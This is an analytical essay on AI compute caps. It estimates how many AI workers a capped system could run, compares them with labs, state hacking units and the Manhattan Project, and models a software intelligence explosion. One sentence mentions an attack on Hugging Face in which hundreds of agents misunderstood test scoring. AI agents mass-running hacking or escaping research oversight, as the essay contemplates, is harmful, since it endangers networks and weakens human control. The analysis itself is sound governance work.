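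Zhan and colleagues' experiment resembles this proposal, with up to 1,024 agents and a six-hour limit. Its results flatten at large sizes but show no hard ceiling. But copying an existing program is easier to divide among agents than research, because they can settle any disagreement about what the copy should do by checking the original.

### When AI research enlarges its own workforce

AI researchers can raise N through their own discoveries, since more efficient software lets more of them run on the same chips. Whether this feedback speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles.

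Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, explains the idea with a toy model. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two AI researchers. The next step can go either way:

- If the next doubling takes three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and progress accelerates until it meets a physical limit.
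- If it takes six papers, they need three months. Each doubling takes half as long again as the one before, and progress slows down.

The boundary is r = 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Above 1, the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three fields of AI, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the uncertainty is large, and only the 90% interval for language models, about 1.1 to 3.2, lies entirely above 1. Paper counts are also a crude measure, since progress in one field often relies on ideas from another. For example, language models use a technique that came from research on image recognition.

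Chan and colleagues worked out what these estimates would mean if AI did all AI research and nothing else held it back. In their model, r equals λ/β, where β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes

(1/2)^(1.40 − 1.01) ≈ 76%

as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

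A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Every experiment and study of human groups described above points to a value below 1. The estimate may be too high because it includes some of the effect of computing power, which was growing rapidly at the same time.

A lower λ would not necessarily bring r below 1, because the historical data mostly determine the ratio of λ to β rather than either number alone. But it would slow the acceleration. If λ were 0.5 and the ratio stayed the same, β would be 0.36 and each doubling would take 91% as long as the one before. Progress would then take about 3.7 years to become ten times as fast, rather than a year and a half.

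### If experiments run short of chips

The case for acceleration is much weaker if research needs more computing power as well as more researchers. Ho and Whitfill made another estimate from the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget between 2022 and 2025. They gave computing power a weight of 0.67, roughly its share of research spending. Using their growth rates for software efficiency (1.1), computing (1.3) and staff (0.85),

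r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96,

which is just below the threshold. This method has its own flaw, since it leaves out research done elsewhere that OpenAI used.

If the supply of chips then stopped growing, only the labour part of research effort could expand. On Ho and Whitfill's assumptions, this cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value, so their range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6. More AI researchers would still speed up progress, but the feedback would fade.

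A chip shortage would slow AI progress less if clever researchers could make do with fewer experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses one formula in which even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. To measure the trade-off between researchers and experiments, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues interpret the results to mean that runaway progress from software alone is impossible if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but still possible if small experiments remain a good guide to large models.

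Forethought suggests that better algorithms offer a way around the problem because they also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. That helps little if labs use the freed computing for larger models, which then need larger experiments. The disagreement affects which chips a cap should limit. If experiments are the bottleneck, a ceiling on training and experimental computing would slow AI-led research more than a limit on the number of AI workers.

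### Copies that make the same mistakes

Some people object that evidence from human teams is a poor guide to AI, because copies of a model should coordinate far better than people do. Trammell accepts much of this. Copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results directly, and they presumably won't leave to found a competitor. He expects that switching from human to AI researchers will cause a large one-time increase in the number that can usefully work together.

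But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. In the experiments in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), groups of agents answered questions by voting or debating, and two agents designed to differ as much as possible did better than sixteen identical ones. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents shared a false belief about how the test scored them.

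A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of numbers. If N copies each make an estimate and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.5, sixteen copies are worth 1.9 independent judges, and a million copies are worth 2.

This applies to judgements, such as whether a research idea is promising or a piece of code is safe. It matters much less when each copy does a different part of a job, which is why a thousand identical agents could still make progress on Pandoc. Shared blind spots also weaken a search, because a thousand copies that all overlook the same flaw in a network are no better at finding it than one.

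Coordination can limit errors too. Kim and colleagues found that mistakes multiplied about 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately, but only about 4-fold where a central agent checked the results. If the checker is a copy of the same model, it may miss errors that all the copies make, so an operator might do better to use a different company's model. Trammell expects developers to learn to make AI teams more varied than human ones, since retraining a model is much easier than changing how a person thinks.

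## Which organisations a given cap would match or exceed

Under a cap of 10^17 FLOP/s, a connected AI system could have about as many workers as a ransomware gang or as a frontier AI lab, depending on how one converts compute into workers. The brain-based conversion uses 10^15 FLOP/s per worker and gives 100 workers, while the token-based conversion uses about 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s per worker and gives about 6,000. For each count, the table names the largest human organisations, by staff, that the AI workforce would roughly match or exceed.

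| Cap (FLOP/s) | Brain-based workers | Organisations matched | Token-based workers | Organisations matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 100 | Conti (65 to just over 100), i-Soon (over 100) | 6,000 | Anthropic (5,300), Google DeepMind (5,600) |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | South Africa's bomb team (300), OpenAI when it built GPT-4 (about 400) | 60,000 | NSA (40,000), Chinese military cyber troops (up to 60,000) |
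| 10^19 | 10,000 | Cyber Mission Force (6,200), Bletchley Park (nearly 10,000) | 600,000 | Manhattan Project (125,310), Tata Consultancy Services (600,000) |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | Chinese military cyber troops (up to 60,000), Stasi staff (91,000) | 6 million | Amazon (1.56 million), Walmart (2.1 million) |

At 10^20, the cap that Aguirre proposed, both conversions give more workers than any AI lab, cyber unit or intelligence agency employs. Their results differ only for larger organisations, such as the Manhattan Project, the big consulting firms and Walmart. The choice of conversion therefore matters to someone worried that the cap would allow a second Manhattan Project, but not to someone who thinks it is too high because it permits more workers than any hacking unit has.

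At lower caps, the two conversions give less consistent results for the organisations that matter most. At 10^19, both counts still exceed every AI lab and the Cyber Mission Force, but only one exceeds the CIA, the NSA and China's cyber troops. At 10^18, the same is true of the labs and the Cyber Mission Force. At 10^17, both counts are smaller than the Cyber Mission Force, though the token-based count falls short by only a few per cent, which is too small a gap to be meaningful with figures this rough.

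Part of the disagreement is about working hours, since 100,000 brains working around the clock could fill 420,000 forty-hour posts, more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) makes the same adjustment, equating the working hours of 33 million to 171 million agents with those of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Counted in hours, the cap of 10^20 exceeds the Manhattan Project under both conversions, and the two conversions give different answers only for the very largest employers.

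For tasks that AI can already do, the token-based count is the better guide because it starts from what a real model used. Its 90% interval at 10^20 runs from 350,000 to 260 million workers, so even the low end is above the brain-based count of 100,000. For whole jobs, both counts may be far too high. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest models on Epoch's general capability index.

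### From an organisation back to a cap

A regulator who wants to keep an AI workforce smaller than a particular organisation can multiply the organisation's staff by the FLOP/s per worker. For a lab with Anthropic's 5,300 people, the two conversions give

5,300 × 10^15 = 5.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s

and

5,300 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

| Workforce to stay below | People | Cap, brain-based | Cap, token-based |
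|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI when it built GPT-4 | about 400 | 4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^15 |
| Scientists and engineers at Los Alamos | about 1,100 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1.9 × 10^16 |
| Cyber Mission Force, teams that target adversaries | about 1,900 | 1.9 × 10^18 | 3.2 × 10^16 |
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 5.3 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Cyber Mission Force, everyone | 6,200 | 6.2 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^17 |

These caps are all below 10^20, by factors of about 16 to about 15,000. A cautious regulator would choose the token-based figure, since a cap based on brains would be much too loose if the token-based count were right.

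But the token-based figure is very uncertain. With Epoch AI's 90% interval, the cap that keeps an AI workforce smaller than Anthropic's staff could be anywhere from 2 × 10^15 to 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The low end is roughly the rated speed of a single H100 chip, and no government could realistically police every computer of that size. Even the central figure of 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s corresponds to only about 150 to 900 H100s at the speeds they usually reach when serving a model. With a cap at that level, many universities and ordinary companies would need permission for that much hardware.

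Aguirre's lower thresholds look permissive by the token-based count. His scheme requires a remote governor's approval for clusters rated at 10^18 FLOP/s or more, which is about 1,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster just under that threshold could run about 15,000 AI workers without approval, nearly three times Anthropic's staff.

Aguirre also wants strict liability for advanced AI, under which developers and operators would pay for any harm even if they were not at fault. Systems below a computing threshold would be exempt from strict liability. He suggests setting this threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, which for inference means at most 10^19 FLOP/s. At that maximum, an exempt system could be equivalent to more people than any AI lab employs, under either conversion.

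### The Manhattan Project at 10^20

Comparing headcounts is only a first step, and the result depends heavily on how AI workers are counted. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the brain-based estimate gives 100,000 workers, fewer than the Manhattan Project's peak of 125,310 jobs. The token-based estimate gives 6 million, about 48 times that peak.

Counting only core specialists changes the result, and the workforce allowed under the cap is then larger under both conversions. Even against 10,000 specialists, the top of the estimated range, the brain-based workforce is ten times as large and the token-based one is 600 times as large.

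Diminishing returns shrink these advantages without reversing them. If output grows as N^λ, and λ is about 0.4, as one experiment with coding agents suggests, then ten times the workers produce 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5 times as much, and 600 times the workers about 13 times as much. As long as people and AI agents lose the same share of their effort to duplication, the larger group always produces more. The verdict could change only if agents worked together less well than people. Suppose λ were 0.4 for agents but 0.5 for people. Then

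100,000^0.4 = 100 = 10,000^0.5,

and the brain-based workforce would only tie with the human specialists, while the token-based one would still produce about five times as much. A ceiling on parallel work, such as Trammell proposes, might make most of the extra agents useless, but the match would stand if the ceiling were at 10,000 workers or more.

Including the physical jobs does change the answer from yes to no under both conversions, and it would still be no under a cap of 10^25. More than 115,000 of the peak jobs were outside the core specialists' work, and most of those involved building or running the plants, which software cannot do.

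A model in Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a sense of how much the remaining human work holds a project back. It describes AI research, where some tasks are open to AI and others only to people. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even an unlimited number of AI workers can raise output to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff could produce alone. Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 it cannot do so at all, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. Applied loosely to the Manhattan Project, with α = 8% for the core specialists' share of the jobs, the formula gives 1.24. Unlimited AI labour would add at most 24% to the project's output, even if all 125,310 people stayed and the specialists moved to other jobs. The formula was never meant for construction work, so this is only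 an illustration.

For an AI lab, the same formula gives much larger gains. With σ = 0.61, AI that could do half the tasks would raise the limit to about 6 times the human output, and AI that could do 90% of them would raise it to about 370 times. If extra work on one task could not make up for less work on another at all, the limits would be 2 and 10 times. In both cases, increasing the share of tasks AI can do raises the limit, while adding workers only brings the lab closer to it.

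A cap of 10^20 exceeds a state hacking unit even after adjusting for diminishing returns and physical work. The brain-based count equates the cap to 100,000 workers, while the Cyber Mission Force's offensive teams have about 1,900 people. Diminishing returns reduce the gap but don't reverse it. Excluding physical posts hardly changes the unit's size because, unlike the Manhattan Project, it has very few of them.

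### Weak workers in large numbers

An operator under a cap could run more workers by using a less capable model that needs less compute, and so might appear to match a much larger organisation. Li and Bye calculate that the AI chips expected from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model. That is 11 to 58 times as many as the same chips could run on the most capable models.

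Whether the larger workforce would be more dangerous depends on the job. Tadepalli criticises the standard economic model of research because it lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which is hard to believe. But ten thousand weak agents could send phishing emails or try known software flaws on ten thousand networks, since each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. A regulator worried about weapons or AI research should therefore count only agents able to do the hardest parts of the work, while one worried about mass surveillance or routine hacking should count weak agents too.

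### A few fast workers or many slow ones

The table assumes that AI workers think at human speed. Under the token-based conversion, a cap of 10^18 FLOP/s permits 60,000 such workers, or 1,200 that think fifty times as fast. Both workforces do the same amount of work in a day but can take very different times to finish a project.

Suppose a project would take one person 100 years, and a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence, by one worker at a time. The 60,000 slow workers can finish the other 90 years of work in less than a day, but they still need ten years for the sequence. The 1,200 fast workers are 50 times as fast, so they finish in about ten weeks. If the whole project could be split up freely, both groups would finish at the same time.

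The fast workers lose this advantage if the sequence consists of waiting rather than thinking. A chemical reaction or a shipment of parts takes as long for an agent at fifty times human speed as for anyone else. Fast workers can still match many slow ones at jobs such as talking to thousands of people at once, because each fast agent can switch between fifty conversations while it waits for replies, provided the hardware has enough memory to hold them all.

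Chips are usually most efficient when they serve many agents at once, and running each agent faster leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Under a cap on the rated speed of hardware, an operator who wanted agents fifty times as fast would therefore get fewer than a fiftieth as many. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the near future of AI, predicts that specialised inference chips will solve much of this problem. It forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. This assumes large gains in efficiency first.

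A million copies at that speed do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed, so a count of running copies can understate a workforce fiftyfold. Published counts are not always based on the same speed. *counting agis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an estimate that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel, each producing ten words a second. Epoch AI puts human thought at 380 words a minute, or about six a second, so those copies would equal roughly 470,000 workers at human speed.

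A cap designer should therefore compare organisations by the work they do in a year. Twenty agents at fifty times human speed would do the work of 1,000 people, though an inspector who found them might think of a small hacking team. Faster agents could also finish sooner. The 1,100 scientists and engineers at Los Alamos took a little over two years to design the bombs. By the token-based count, 1,100 agents at fifty times human speed would use about 9.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is under a cap of 10^18. They could do the same amount of thinking in less than three weeks, but the laboratory also had to run experiments and wait for uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would have shortened neither by much.

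### How the count grows under a fixed cap

All the token-based figures above describe GPT-5 in October 2025. Models have since become more efficient, so the same caps already permit more workers.

Estimating this growth is difficult because companies publish prices more often than FLOP. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out the fall in computation from the fall in prices. They collected the cheapest prices at which models reached a given score on several tests between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can run and which competition should therefore keep close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, which breaks down into

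5.3 ≈ 1.15 × 1.43 × 3.2.

The 1.15 figure reflects competition and similar causes, and the 1.43 figure reflects cheaper hardware. Only the 3.2 figure, which has a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8, reflects a reduction in computation, the only one of these changes that lets a capped system run more workers. A similar calculation for a mathematics test gave 3.3.

In October 2026, Tadepalli combined the estimate for GPQA Diamond with three others based on training efficiency, and estimated that computation per task falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, with a range from about 1.5 to 7.5. The training estimates do not directly measure inference, but they make the result less dependent on one small set of models.

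The next table applies these rates to the cap of 10^20, starting from 6 million workers in October 2025. The last row shows the result of mistakenly treating the thirteenfold yearly fall in prices as a fall in computation.

| Yearly fall in computation per task | October 2026 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 million | 14 million | 20 million |
| 2.5 times (central estimate) | 15 million | 38 million | 94 million |
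| 7.5 times | 45 million | 340 million | 2.5 billion |
| 13 times (prices, used by mistake) | 78 million | 1 billion | 13 billion |

At the central rate, a single connected system under the cap would have nearly as many workers in October 2028 as the United States has knowledge workers, which Li and Bye put at about 100 million. At the rate in the price row, it would have more workers than the world has people. The worker counts in the lower rows of the first table grow at the same rate. By October 2026, a cap of 10^18 FLOP/s permitted about 150,000 workers, up from 60,000 and more than the number of jobs in the Manhattan Project at its peak. The cap needed to keep a system smaller than Anthropic's staff had fallen from 9 × 10^16 to about 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

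The thirteenfold figure comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which found that the price of a given level of performance on five tests had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. A summary of that work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), compares two OpenAI models that scored 75% on GPQA Diamond. The first cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 0.04 cents a question, or 750 times less. Such prices depend on competition, chip costs and what a company chooses to charge, as well as on computation. According to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), the price of AI tokens and the price of renting the chips that produce them moved in opposite directions in 2026.

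The central rate of 2.5 could easily be wrong for the work that matters here, because science questions with short answers are very different from days of programming or hacking. Gundlach and colleagues also studied SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs that is closer to an agent's work, but they had so few data points that the result fits anything from no improvement to a more than twentyfold yearly gain after adjusting for hardware. Their figure of 3.2 for GPQA Diamond covers only open models that were the best value when they appeared. Across all the open models in the data, computation per task did not clearly fall. An operator under a cap would presumably pick the most efficient models, so 3.2 seems more relevant.

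An operator who always used the newest model on the hardest problems might get fewer workers under the same cap over time, though more capable ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. But once a model has reached a difficult level of performance, the cost of that level tends to fall quickly. Prices for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

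Hardware can add to the growth if regulators count the rated speed of chips instead of the arithmetic that a system performs. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a shortage of memory space can leave both a chip's arithmetic units and its memory connections underused. Newer hardware suits agents better. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its rated 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each rated FLOP/s could thus support about

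4.6 / 2.6 ≈ 1.8

times as many agents as a year earlier. A cap on the arithmetic actually performed would avoid most of this growth, but regulators would find it harder to check than the number and type of chips in a building.

The rate of efficiency progress may also change once AI does more of the research behind it. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed for acceleration to sustain itself. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of the paper's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against treating that share as a probability because it depends on uncertain historical data. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, which also determines how fast a fixed cap becomes outdated.

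Aguirre's plan would let the international agency address this problem by lowering the limit as algorithms improve. To hold the workforce at 6 million from October 2025, the agency would have to cut the cap from 10^20 to 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s after one year and to 1.6 × 10^19 after two. After five years, the cap would be about 10^18, the speed at which clusters start to need permission under the plan. Companies that had built data centres for the old limit would probably fight each cut. The agency would also need reliable figures for the computation that models use per task, which Gundlach and colleagues urge evaluators to publish more widely.
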